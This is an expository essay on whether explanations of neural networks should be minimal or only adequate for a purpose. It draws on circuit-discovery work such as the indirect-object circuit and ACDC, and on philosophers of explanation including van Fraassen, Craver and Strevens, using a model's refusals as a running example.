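# Must a good explanation of a neural network be minimal, or only adequate for a purpose?

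## Circuits and the standards they are judged by

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, often billions of them, set by an automatic training process. Its developers can read every weight, but that does not tell them how the weights together produce an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies this. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it better. Much of the field's work has the narrower aim of finding the smallest part of the network that produces one chosen behaviour. It remains unsettled whether a good explanation must be minimal in this sense or only adequate for its intended use. Most of the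 vocabulary for this debate comes from a few experiments on language models.

### Components, ablation and patching

To single out part of a network, researchers first have to decide what the parts are. They usually draw the network as a graph whose nodes are components, which may be single neurons or much larger units, and whose edges run from each component to the components that read its output. Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has a set of attention heads, which carry information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes the information at each token separately. These components read from a shared running sum, the residual stream, and add their outputs back to it, so an early head can feed any component in a later layer. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery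 for Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, worked with more than 79,000 in the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2b. A circuit is a subset of the components, with the edges between them, that someone proposes as the mechanism for a given behaviour.

Researchers test such proposals by interfering with the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero or an average. Patching replaces the component's activity with its activity on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy case with three components, A, B and C, of which only C connects to the output. Suppose a "clean" input switches A and B on, while a "corrupted" input, altered so that the behaviour disappears,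 leaves both off.

If C computes "A and B", then patching A's corrupted value into the clean run switches C off, but patching A's clean value into the corrupted run does nothing, because B is still off. If C computes "A or B", the results swap. Corrupting A in the clean run changes nothing, since B alone keeps C on, while restoring A in the corrupted run switches C on. Which experiment reveals that A matters therefore depends on how C combines A and B, which the experimenter does not yet know.

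Whether a circuit "works" also depends on what replaces the output of the rest of the network. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how language models learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt. In one model, Qwen3-4B, they kept the 67 attention heads they had identified as responsible for the task and replaced the output of every other head at the point where the model answers. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the model's margin in favour of the right label (the difference in log-probability) fell from +1.13 to −0.79 on one set of prompts. A random set of heads of the same size scored −0.83, so the test could not distinguish the identified circuit from an arbitrary one. It did distinguish them when the replacements were averages over closely matched prompts.

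### The indirect object circuit

The standard example of a circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The paper measured success by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the other name. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

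Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used a form of patching that changes what one head passes directly to chosen later components while every other head stays fixed. This showed them which heads feed the output, then which heads feed those, and so on. They ended with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
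|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that information to signal the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
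| Negative name mover | 2 | Push against the name being copied, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are knocked out |

The algorithm is short when put in words: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Surprisingly, knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads that had contributed little until then took over the job.

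The figure of 26 covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running, and when they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit is small partly because the count leaves out these MLPs.

### Faithful, complete, minimal

Wang and colleagues defined three criteria for checking the circuit, all based on one quantity, F. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when the heads in C run normally and an average replaces the output of every other head. These averages come from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so they preserve the sentence structure but erase the information about which name repeats.

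Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the 26-head circuit, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so Wang and colleagues report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness requires the circuit C and the model M to perform similarly when the same components are knocked out of both. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| should be small, where ∖ K means "with K knocked out". This test is meant to catch redundant components that the circuit leaves out. For example, a model might have two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, and answer correctly if either chain does. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful. But when all of C₁ is knocked out, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still answers correctly through C₂. C₁ is therefore incomplete, because it omits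 half of what the model uses.

Minimality is meant to exclude components that contribute nothing. It requires that for every component v in the circuit C, there is some set K of the circuit's other components such that |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large. In other words, removing any component must make a large difference once some set of the others has been removed. In the two-chain model, C₁ and C₂ together meet this requirement. For any v in C₁, K can be the whole of C₂, because once C₂ is gone, removing v breaks C₁ and the behaviour fails.

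This definition does not require a minimal circuit to be the smallest possible. The union of the two chains counts as minimal even though it is twice the size that faithfulness needs, because the definition does not compare it with any other circuit. The published circuit is not the smallest faithful one either. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit that leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. It has 13 heads, half as many as the published circuit, and its faithfulness gap is 0.1, so it does better on both size and faithfulness. But it is less complete. When Wang and colleagues knocked out random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, the naive circuit's performance suffered far more than the model's.

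The larger circuit is not complete either. A greedy search for the most damaging sets K found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the whole of the original logit difference, and the two circuits did about equally badly under that search. The minimality test is also lenient. The experimenter may pick a different K for each head, and a head passed if removing it changed the score by 1% of the original logit difference. One backup head, head 9 in the last layer (counting from zero), passed because removing it moved the score from 0.45 to 0.41 after all the other name-moving heads and the negative heads had been removed. Passing shows that a head has some effect for at least one choice of K, which is all the criterion was meant to establish.

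Later work has set stricter tests for calling a circuit minimal. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that fit formulas to data, patches everything outside the circuit and then each component inside it, one at a time. The circuit is minimal only if patching each component lowers performance by at least a set amount. The two-chain circuit fails this test because either chain can compensate for a break in the other.

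### How smallness became the standard

The whole network, treated as a circuit, satisfies both faithfulness and completeness. Its behavior matches the model's exactly, and it still matches when the same parts of both are damaged. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), which looks for the parts of language models that predict each token from the one before, points out that the full model is necessary and sufficient for everything it does. Yet nobody learns anything from being handed the full model. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, note that one could in principle write out a language model as a single enormous mathematical function, but that this description would be useless for explaining what the model does in a given context.

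The 2022 minimality criterion excludes the whole network as an explanation only if some components never matter to the behaviour. If every component mattered under some ablation, the whole network would pass and be as unreadable as before. Explanations therefore also need a limit on length so that readers can understand them. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) tie comprehension to compression, arguing that a good explanation exploits regularities to say more with less. They also warn that different measures of simplicity may rank the same explanations differently. The IOI account, for example, can be counted as 26 parts or as three steps.

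Circuit researchers came to measure minimality by counting parts. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) describe the view that smaller circuits are more interpretable as a common convention, and cite seven papers that follow it. By then the meaning of "minimal" had changed. A survey, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), lists the three criteria of 2022 and adds that minimality is also called sparsity. Sun defines circuit discovery as the search for a minimal subgraph that keeps performance within a set margin. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, from one that nearly any pruned circuit meets to one that only the smallest possible circuit meets.

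Automation pushed the same way. Conmy and colleagues observed that circuit researchers all followed one routine. They chose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric; they chose the units of the graph; then they patched repeatedly to strip away as much of the graph as they could. The third step is mechanical, and Conmy and colleagues wrote an algorithm for it, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts from the full graph and moves from the output back towards the input. At each edge it does the following:

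1. Remove the edge provisionally, by replacing what flows along it with the value from a corrupted input.
2. Measure how far the pruned graph's predictions now lie from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

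A larger τ gives a smaller circuit. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five component types in their circuit.

The toy example shows how ACDC handles redundancy. Suppose C computes "A or B", and ACDC tries the edge from A first. It removes that edge because B keeps C on and the output doesn't change. It then tries removing the edge from B, but the output fails, so it puts the edge back. The resulting circuit, B and C, is small and faithful, but it omits A, which the 2022 criteria would have kept. Had the search tried B first, it would have returned A and C instead. The resulting circuit doesn't show that its contents depended on the search order. Conmy and colleagues found one case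 in which the order affected their results. They also found that the method is sensitive to its settings and prone to miss the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Those heads lower the logit difference, so a search that rewards a high logit difference tends to remove them.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes later, faster methods. Some estimate each edge's effect from gradients, and others use optimisation to learn which edges to keep. Most still return a single sparse subgraph per behaviour, although even for IOI different families of prompts can yield different circuits.

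### Small, relevant, useful

Conmy and colleagues wanted to know whether a method leaves out components that take no part in the behaviour. They had no direct measure of this, so they used edge counts as an acknowledged proxy, reasoning that a circuit with fewer edges and a low divergence is less likely to include such components. *Bigram Subnetworks* supports this reasoning. Its search learns which weights to keep, with an adjustable penalty on size. With the penalty at zero, most subnetworks kept about half the model's weights, many of which had little effect. With a moderate penalty, the search kept about 900,000 of the 85 million weights in GPT-2 small, and the subnetwork's predictions still correlated at 0.95 with simple word-pair statistics.

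Favouring small explanations helps to remove irrelevant parts, but it also removes relevant parts that have a substitute, as the "or" circuit shows. An explanation may also have to be large because many parts are relevant. Gao and Gao's final circuit for Qwen3-4B has 189 heads, including "readers", which look up the labels of matching examples. Knocking out the readers as a group removed 0.74 of the margin, while knocking out random heads removed almost none. No single reader accounted for more than 0.09, so nearly all of them look dispensable when judged one at a time. Gao and Gao have not run the conditional test of 2022, so it is unknown how many of the 189 heads would pass it. They chose to describe whole populations of heads rather than offer a minimal set.

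A component count or ablation score cannot establish whether an explanation serves its user. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want interpretability researchers to judge their results by the concrete decisions and interventions those results make possible outside the field. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability, criticizes many methods for presenting information about a model without specifying who should use it, how, or for what purpose.

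The IOI study includes a small test of this kind. Knowing that the model works by spotting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the other name too, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of "John" instead did not cause this failure. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. Their prediction used only the fact that the algorithm looks for duplicates, so they could have made it from either the 13-head circuit or the 26-head one. An engineer who wanted to fix the error inside the network would also need to know which heads to change and whether any backup heads would undo the fix.

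## Stating the question the explanation must answer

Which circuit is good enough for indirect object identification thus depends on whether its user wants to predict the model's errors or repair them. Bas van Fraassen offered a theory of this kind of dependence in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He argued that an explanation answers a why-question, and that two people can ask different why-questions in the same words.

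### Topic, contrast and relevance

One of van Fraassen's examples is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The speaker may want to know why Adam ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than hand it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the second question. It is no answer to the first, since any fruit would have dealt with the hunger. Van Fraassen therefore defines a why-question by three things:

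- the topic P, which is the fact that the asker wants explained;
- the contrast class X, a set of alternatives that includes P;
- the relevance relation R, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason.

A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that P is true, that the other alternatives in X are false, that A is true, and that A bears the relation R to P and X. The relation R matters when a father asks his son why the porch light is on. If he wants to hear that guests are coming, "The switch is closed and the current is reaching the bulb" is an impudent reply. It is the reply he needs if the two of them are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit.

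Van Fraassen denies that such partial answers add up to one complete explanation. In his example of a fatal car crash, the physician cites a haemorrhage, the lawyer the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder a defect in the brakes and the town planner the tall shrubs at the bend. The planner holds the brakes fixed and considers what would have happened with lower shrubs, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubs fixed and considers better brakes, and nobody can do both at once. Van Fraassen says that even an omniscient being would have all the information but no explanation until it took an interest in something in particular. The developers of a neural network are in this position to a lesser degree, since they can read every weight.

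He takes a similar view of simplicity. People have good reason to prefer a simple theory, because it is easier to use, but he thinks it is absurd to suppose that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated. If he is right, a circuit's small size makes it easier for readers to use but is not evidence that the network works that way. To treat small size as evidence, we would need some further fact about how training shapes networks.

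### Three questions about one refusal

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to pick a lock, and the model replies "I can't help with that."

A safety engineer asks why the model refused a request rather than complied. To look for the internal causes that determine which it does, the engineer can take a similar request that the model answers, patch activity from that run into the refusing run, and see which patches turn the refusal into compliance. *Position: Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) also uses refusal as its running example, and limits what each experiment can support. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activity, that supports only the claim that refusal is readable there. If changing the activity changes the refusal rate, the engineer may claim a causal effect under the tested conditions, but not yet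 that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same intervention will work on a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusals).

A product designer asks why the model wrote "I can't help with that" rather than "I'm not able to assist." Both replies are refusals, so the causes that the engineer found are irrelevant here, just as Adam's hunger was. The designer needs to know what made one phrase more probable than the other, perhaps a habit from training or a word earlier in the conversation. We can test for this by patching in activity from runs where the model refused in the other words and measuring how the relative probability of the two phrases changes. But there may be no such cause, because chat models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw. If both phrases were equally likely, no fact about the network explains the choice. Similarly, van Fraassen argues that we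 can explain the decay of a uranium atom as a case of uranium decaying, but not why it decayed at that moment.

The company that runs the model asks whether it will refuse next month's harmful requests. Answering this requires a forecast, which a theory of why-questions doesn't cover. But people who ask for explanations of AI systems often want answers to such questions too. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing explanation methods, lists what-if, how-to and global-pattern questions alongside "why" and "why not". The company needs to know what the new requests will be like and whether the causes of refusal stay the same across them. One patching experiment on one lock-picking prompt gives very little evidence about either. A better test is to fix an explanation now, use it to predict the model's replies to later requests, and count the errors. If past refusal rates predict those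 replies just as well, the company doesn't need a circuit for this purpose.

### Adequacy for a purpose

Philosophers of science have a standard for judging models by such uses, called adequacy for purpose. In the weaker sense, a model is adequate if using it achieves the purpose on one particular occasion. In the stronger sense, a model is adequate if a given kind of user, applying it by a given method in a given range of circumstances, is very likely to achieve the purpose. For example, a storm-surge model is adequate in the stronger sense if forecasters who follow their usual procedure will almost always predict correctly whether the water will pass a dangerous level in the next 48 hours.

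How well the model matches its target is then only one consideration among several. A model can succeed despite a known error if a later step in the procedure corrects for it, and very accurate equations are not enough if users cannot find the explanatory information in them. Similarly, an account of refusal that names 200 attention heads might suit an engineer with software to patch them all, but be useless to an auditor who has one afternoon and no access to the weights. Even if it is accurate, the account would be inadequate for the auditor's use, though only for that use, and the remedy may be to give the auditor better tools rather than a shorter account.

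Adequacy can be hard to establish in advance. The company cannot yet test an explanation on next month's requests, so it has to test it on other requests and argue that the differences do not matter. Engineers who model how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor have the same difficulty. They can check their model against releases of other materials elsewhere, but if those places were flat and the reactor stands among hills, good results only weakly support using the model for the reactor. Last month's requests may also be a poor guide to next month's if jailbreak writers have since changed their methods.

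### Can anything explain anything?

If the asker's interests settle what counts as relevant, a bad explanation may pass as a good one. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made this objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), and Lloyd and Anderson set out its main example in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993). In the example, the topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class contains the other dates that year, and the relevance relation R is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets counts as a relevant answer, and astrological theory may favour the right date. Because one can always devise a relation that links two facts, Kitcher and Salmon concluded that on van Fraassen's theory almost anything can explain almost anything.

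Lloyd and Anderson reply that the objection misreads van Fraassen, who wrote that no factor is explanatorily relevant "unless it is scientifically relevant". Context only chooses among the factors that accepted science already recognises. Astrology is not accepted science, so he too would reject the question about Kennedy. Kitcher and Salmon had anticipated this defence. They argued that if van Fraassen restricts the relevance relation, he must grant that theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observations, which his philosophy of science denies.

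Salmon's solution was to let the asker's interests determine which factors are salient, while treating whether a factor is relevant as an objective matter. Lloyd and Anderson think that the two sides would accept and reject the same explanations in practice, and that they disagree only about what objectivity is. Interpretability researchers can adopt Salmon's distinction without settling that dispute, because they can test for relevance directly. A component is causally relevant to a refusal if changing it would change the refusal. This test excludes astrological factors but includes many of a large network's components, since many have a slight effect on any output.

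### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Kitcher and Salmon's worry has turned out to be practical. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis identified brain regions whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. Because it tested a great many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, some passed by chance.

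The counterpart in interpretability is a network with random weights. It contains no learned mechanism, so a method that finds one there is unreliable. Méloux and colleagues list earlier reports of this happening with several kinds of method, including circuit discovery. Their own experiments use probes, which are simple models trained to read a property off a network's activity. They trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activity of BERT, an early language model, and of 100 copies of BERT with randomised weights. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. This is probably because a random network's activity still carries information about which words a review contains, and a probe can learn from those words alone.

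BERT's middle layers did beat the random copies when the probes had to identify parts of speech. In a third test, Méloux and colleagues had probes predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activity that the place names produced in Pythia-160m, another small language model. This time they kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and randomised only the layers above. Probes explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and still explained about 38% after the random layers. They did better with the trained model's final layers, so training had added some geographical structure beyond what was in the embeddings.

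The control is easy to apply. Researchers run their method on the real network and on B randomised ones, and compute

p = (1 + the number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

Twenty randomised networks are enough for p to fall just below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Méloux and colleagues stress that this is a weak test. A probe that does better on the trained network than on the random copies has found something that training produced, but the network may not use it.

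### What the purpose settles and what it leaves open

To make explanations testable more generally, Méloux and colleagues treat each one as a simplified stand-in for the network, which a researcher consults instead of the network itself. The researcher first makes three choices:

1. a distribution μ over queries, such as "what would the output be if this head were off?", which also fixes how much each query counts;
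2. a class E of allowed explanations, such as circuits or probes;
3. an error measure D, for the distance between the explanation's answer and the network's.

Write q(N) for the network's answer to query q, and S(q) for the answer that explanation e gives. The average error of e is

L(e) = 𝔼 [ D( q(N), S(q) ) ], with q drawn from μ,

and the best explanation is the member of E with the lowest L. No set of choices is correct apart from a purpose. Once the researcher has made them, however, it is a fact about the network which explanation scores best, and the researcher can be wrong about it. This is Salmon's division in mathematical form. The three questions about refusal might translate as follows.

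| Question | Queries | Allowed explanations | Error measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why refuse rather than comply? | What happens on this prompt if given components change? | Sets of components | Wrong predictions of refusal or compliance |
| Why this wording? | What do such changes do to the wording, if the model refuses either way? | Sets of components, or earlier words in the conversation | Error in the predicted relative probability of the two phrases |
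| Will it refuse next month? | What is the reply to each new request? | Any rule that predicts refusals, even one that ignores the network's internals | Share of wrong predictions, with missed failures to refuse weighted more heavily |

The size of the best explanation can depend on the choice of queries. Méloux and colleagues demonstrate this with a network much like the "A or B" case described earlier. The input is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Suppose the only query is what the network outputs for each input. Circuits with A alone, B alone or both make no errors, so anyone who prefers small circuits will pick one with a single component.

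We can now add the query "what happens if someone forces A to 1?" The real network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit with only B omits A, so it still predicts that the output will copy the input, which is wrong whenever the input is 0. The circuit with only A fails in the same way when someone forces B to 1. Only the circuit with both components answers every query correctly, so an engineer who plans to edit the network needs both, although either one is enough to predict the unedited network's outputs.

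In this scheme, the researcher adds minimality as a restriction on E or a preference among its members. There can be good reasons for it. Méloux and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. But the restriction may also reduce accuracy too much, which the researcher can check. If even the best explanation of the permitted size has a high L, the researcher can't answer the queries with an explanation that short.

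The scheme has two gaps. A researcher can still choose the queries, the class or the error measure to make a favoured explanation score best, and Méloux and colleagues ask only that the researcher report the choice. They also exclude studies of what people understand from an explanation, so an account of refusal could have an L of zero and still be useless to the auditor who has only one afternoon.

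Joshi and colleagues share the concern about unstated choices. They accept that different uses need different strengths of evidence, but warn that "pragmatism without discipline can become an excuse for vagueness". They have in mind researchers who claim success on easy substitute tasks and avoid the harder question of whether the result holds under new conditions. In a pilot study, they compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the method supported. A typical case is a patching result described as "the circuit" for a behaviour, when the experiment had shown only that changing those components changes the output. Some of these may just be habits of phrasing. Most papers did not state which causal quantity they were estimating, so Joshi and colleagues had to judge the strength of each claim from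 verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates".

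## Deciding which details belong in the explanation

A patching experiment can show that changing a component changes the reply, but someone still has to decide whether to include that component in the explanation. An explanation that included every component with even a slight effect would be nearly as long as the network. Philosophers of science have proposed several rules for choosing. The rules differ most in how they treat redundant parts. These parts are also a problem for circuit researchers, so a toy circuit with a backup component is a useful test case.

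Suppose a model refuses harmful requests using two components, A and B. A switches on whenever the request is harmful. B is a backup that switches on when the request is harmful and A is off. The model refuses if either is on. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit work roughly like B.

| Run | A | B | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | off | off | complies |
| Harmful request | on | off | refuses |
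| Harmful request, A ablated | off | on | refuses |
| Harmful request, both ablated | off | off | complies |

### Craver's test for the parts of a mechanism

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether something is a working part of a mechanism. It is a working part if some change to its activity changes what the whole mechanism does, and some change to what the whole does changes its activity. Critics objected that the second condition makes no sense because the activity of the whole includes the activity of the part, so nobody can change the whole first and then see whether the part responds.

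Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, meet the objection by having the experimenter act on the input that starts the process. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head, and the candidate part is a sensory neuron called ALML. Three experiments together are enough to show that the neuron is part of the mechanism:

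1. Touch the worm while blocking the neuron, and find that the retreat fails or changes.
2. Stimulate the neuron directly, and find that the worm retreats.
3. Touch the worm, and find that the neuron fires as the worm retreats.

The neuron's activity also has to match across the experiments. If a touch makes the neuron fire in oscillating bursts, but the experimenter drives it with a steady train of 80 spikes a second, the second and third experiments involve different activity. Interpretability researchers run the same risk when they amplify a component far beyond any value it takes on real inputs.

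In the toy circuit, A passes the second and third experiments but fails the first, because B takes over when A is blocked. B passes only the second, because forcing B on makes the model refuse a harmless request, but B stays off during an ordinary refusal. Neither component passes all three, though together they are the entire mechanism.

Craver and colleagues expect failures of this kind, and they claim only that passing the test is sufficient evidence, not that it is necessary. Removing one kidney usually leaves the concentration of a person's blood unchanged, although both kidneys had been regulating it. The test also misses parts that have to stay fixed. A bicycle needs its bottom bracket, the part of the frame that holds the pedal spindle, but nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket. A network component that gives the same output on every input would fail in the same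 way. Ablating it by replacing its output with the average would have no effect, because the average is its normal output.

The test relies on Craver and colleagues' definition, in which being part of a mechanism means lying causally between its input and its output. Both kidneys meet this definition, because both are at work. In the toy circuit, only A meets it on an ordinary run, but B meets it when A is ablated. B is therefore part of the mechanism by which the model keeps refusing after damage, but not of the one by which the intact model refuses. This fits their view that a mechanism is always the mechanism of some particular activity.

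To find a backup, researchers have to remove components in combination. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes as its example an experiment on mice that had to hold a planned movement in mind through a delay. Neurons in a motor region on both sides of the brain carried the plan. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the delay. Either side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. The same comparison works on the toy circuit. Ablating A or B alone changes nothing, which would also be true if both were idle. The refusals stop only when both are ablated together.

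Hu and colleagues add that the effect of an ablation depends partly on how the rest of the system reacts. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts song at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. In language models, later components partly compensate for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies with the input. An ablation score is therefore a poor measure of how much a component normally contributes, and it doesn't show what the component does. To support a claim about what a component does, Hu and colleagues want researchers to name the operation in advance and predict which later quantities a disturbance should change and which it should not.

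### All the relevant details

Critics have accused Craver and his allies of holding that more detail always makes a better explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* traces the charge to cases such as the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse. The model includes the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane but does not describe the molecular machinery that opens them, so Craver judged it a "mechanism sketch".

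Craver and David Kaplan argue in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that a complete explanation contains all the details relevant to the phenomenon, which is far less than everything true of the mechanism. They take the phenomenon to be a contrast, as van Fraassen did, so a detail relevant to one contrast may be irrelevant to another. Boone and Piccinini go further in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, arguing that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation abstracts, because one of its purposes is to identify the features that produce a general phenomenon.

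An explanation can also have too little detail. Siegel and Craver (2023) argue in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that an account of how a mechanism works must reveal something about its insides, though it need not describe them all. Saying that a pill brings on sleep because of its "dormitive virtue" only restates the effect. But a statement can explain one fact and not another. The gas law helps explain why a balloon burst when a girl heated it with a hairdryer, since it relates temperature to volume. It cannot explain why gases expand when heated, because that is what it states. Similarly, the rule "this model refuses when its internal harmfulness score passes a threshold" could explain why the model refused a particular request, but not how the network arrives at the score.

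It is hard to say what "relevant" excludes. If every factor that makes any difference to the phenomenon were relevant, an explanation of how a gas behaves would have to include the forces between individual molecules, which physicists normally leave out. Almost any weight in a network would also be relevant, since changing it shifts the output probabilities a little. Choosing a coarse contrast, such as refusal versus compliance, helps because most of those shifts don't turn one into the other. Once the contrast is fixed, Craver and Kaplan's rule determines whether an explanation of the toy circuit needs B. An explanation of why the model still refuses after A fails must include B, but an explanation of ordinary refusals is complete without it.

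### Stripping facts from a derivation

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens gives a procedure for excluding details from an explanation. It starts with true statements about the causes of an event, from which one can deduce that the event occurs. The deduction must follow the actual causal process from cause to effect. One then deletes every statement the deduction doesn't need and weakens the rest as far as the deduction allows. The remaining statements are the explanation. If the event is that a window broke, the explanation omits the rock's exact path, which affected only how the glass broke, and keeps the statement that a sufficiently heavy object struck the window fast enough.

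Deleting a statement is different from supposing it false. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) illustrates this with a prince who breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it, while the sultan's mother stands by to throw another if he fails. If we suppose that the prince didn't throw, the jar still breaks, so his throw seems to make no difference. But if we delete the throw from a list of conditions that includes it, the jar's position and the laws of physics, but not the mother, it no longer follows that the jar breaks, so the throw is a cause. Adding the mother to the list would make the throw redundant there, but Strevens, who is reviving a theory of John Mackie's, needs only one true list in which the throw is indispensable.

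For the toy circuit, such a list could state that the request is harmful, that A is on when a request is harmful, and that the model refuses when A is on. Refusal follows from these three statements together but not from any two of them, so A belongs in the explanation and B does not appear. A rival list could state that the request is harmful, that B switches on if A is off, and that the model refuses if either is on. Refusal follows from this list too, without any statement that A was on. Strevens excludes the second list because the deduction has to follow the causal process that took place, and B did nothing on this run. If A and B had both been on, each would have been part of a real process with a good deduction through it, so both would count as causes, though either deduction would explain the refusal.

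Ablation, by contrast, puts A into its "off" state and lets the rest of the network respond. Suppose a search ablated whole components one at a time, beginning with A. The model would still refuse, so the search would discard A. B would then be necessary for the refusal, and the search would return a circuit containing only B, which does nothing in ordinary use. ACDC would avoid this error because it cuts single edges. Cutting only the edge from A to the output leaves B off, so the refusal fails and ACDC restores the edge.

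Strevens also allows an explanation to assume that some parts do what they do without saying how. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they left every MLP running and explained only the attention heads. On Strevens's view, such an explanation is acceptable relative to what it presupposes, and explaining how the presupposed parts work would deepen it.

### A short list or an abstract statement

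The instruction to weaken statements has a consequence for circuits. Imagine a model with 100 attention heads that each add 0.2 to a refusal score on a certain harmful request. The model refuses if the score reaches 10, and no head ever contributes a negative amount. A search for the fewest components would return a list of 50 heads, since 50 × 0.2 = 10, but about 10²⁹ different lists would work equally well.

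Strevens's procedure replaces each of these lists with the weaker statement that the score was at least 10. Each list implies this statement, but the statement does not imply that any particular 50 heads were active. It is still enough to derive the refusal. The resulting explanation is short and covers all 100 heads without singling out any of them.

Stephen Yablo reached a similar conclusion in *Mental Causation* (1992). In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. Citing the triangle's being scarlet as the cause is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one, and citing its being coloured is too general, since the pigeon would have ignored a green one. Yablo calls the triangle's being red "proportional" to the effect. James Woodward applies a related idea to variables. He prefers a variable whose different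 values go with different values of the effect, so that the explanation shows which changes would matter and leaves out distinctions that would not.

The refusal score is proportional in this sense, which researchers could check. Woodward calls fine details conditionally irrelevant if knowing them adds no information about the effect once we know the value of a coarser variable. Researchers could raise the contributions of some heads, lower those of others by the same total, and see whether refusals change. If they do, it matters which heads supplied the score, and the abstract statement leaves that out.

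Some dispute that the coarser statement explains better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to Woodward's own theory, which judges an explanation partly by how many questions it answers about what would have happened if things had been different. A complete list of the heads' contributions answers more of these questions than the score does, including what would happen if someone doubled one head's output. By that measure, the most detailed account would always be best. The encyclopedia replies that smoking explains most cases of lung cancer, while any single carcinogen in the smoke explains only a narrow subset. The extra answers are also useful only to someone who might act on them, such as an engineer who plans to edit a single head.

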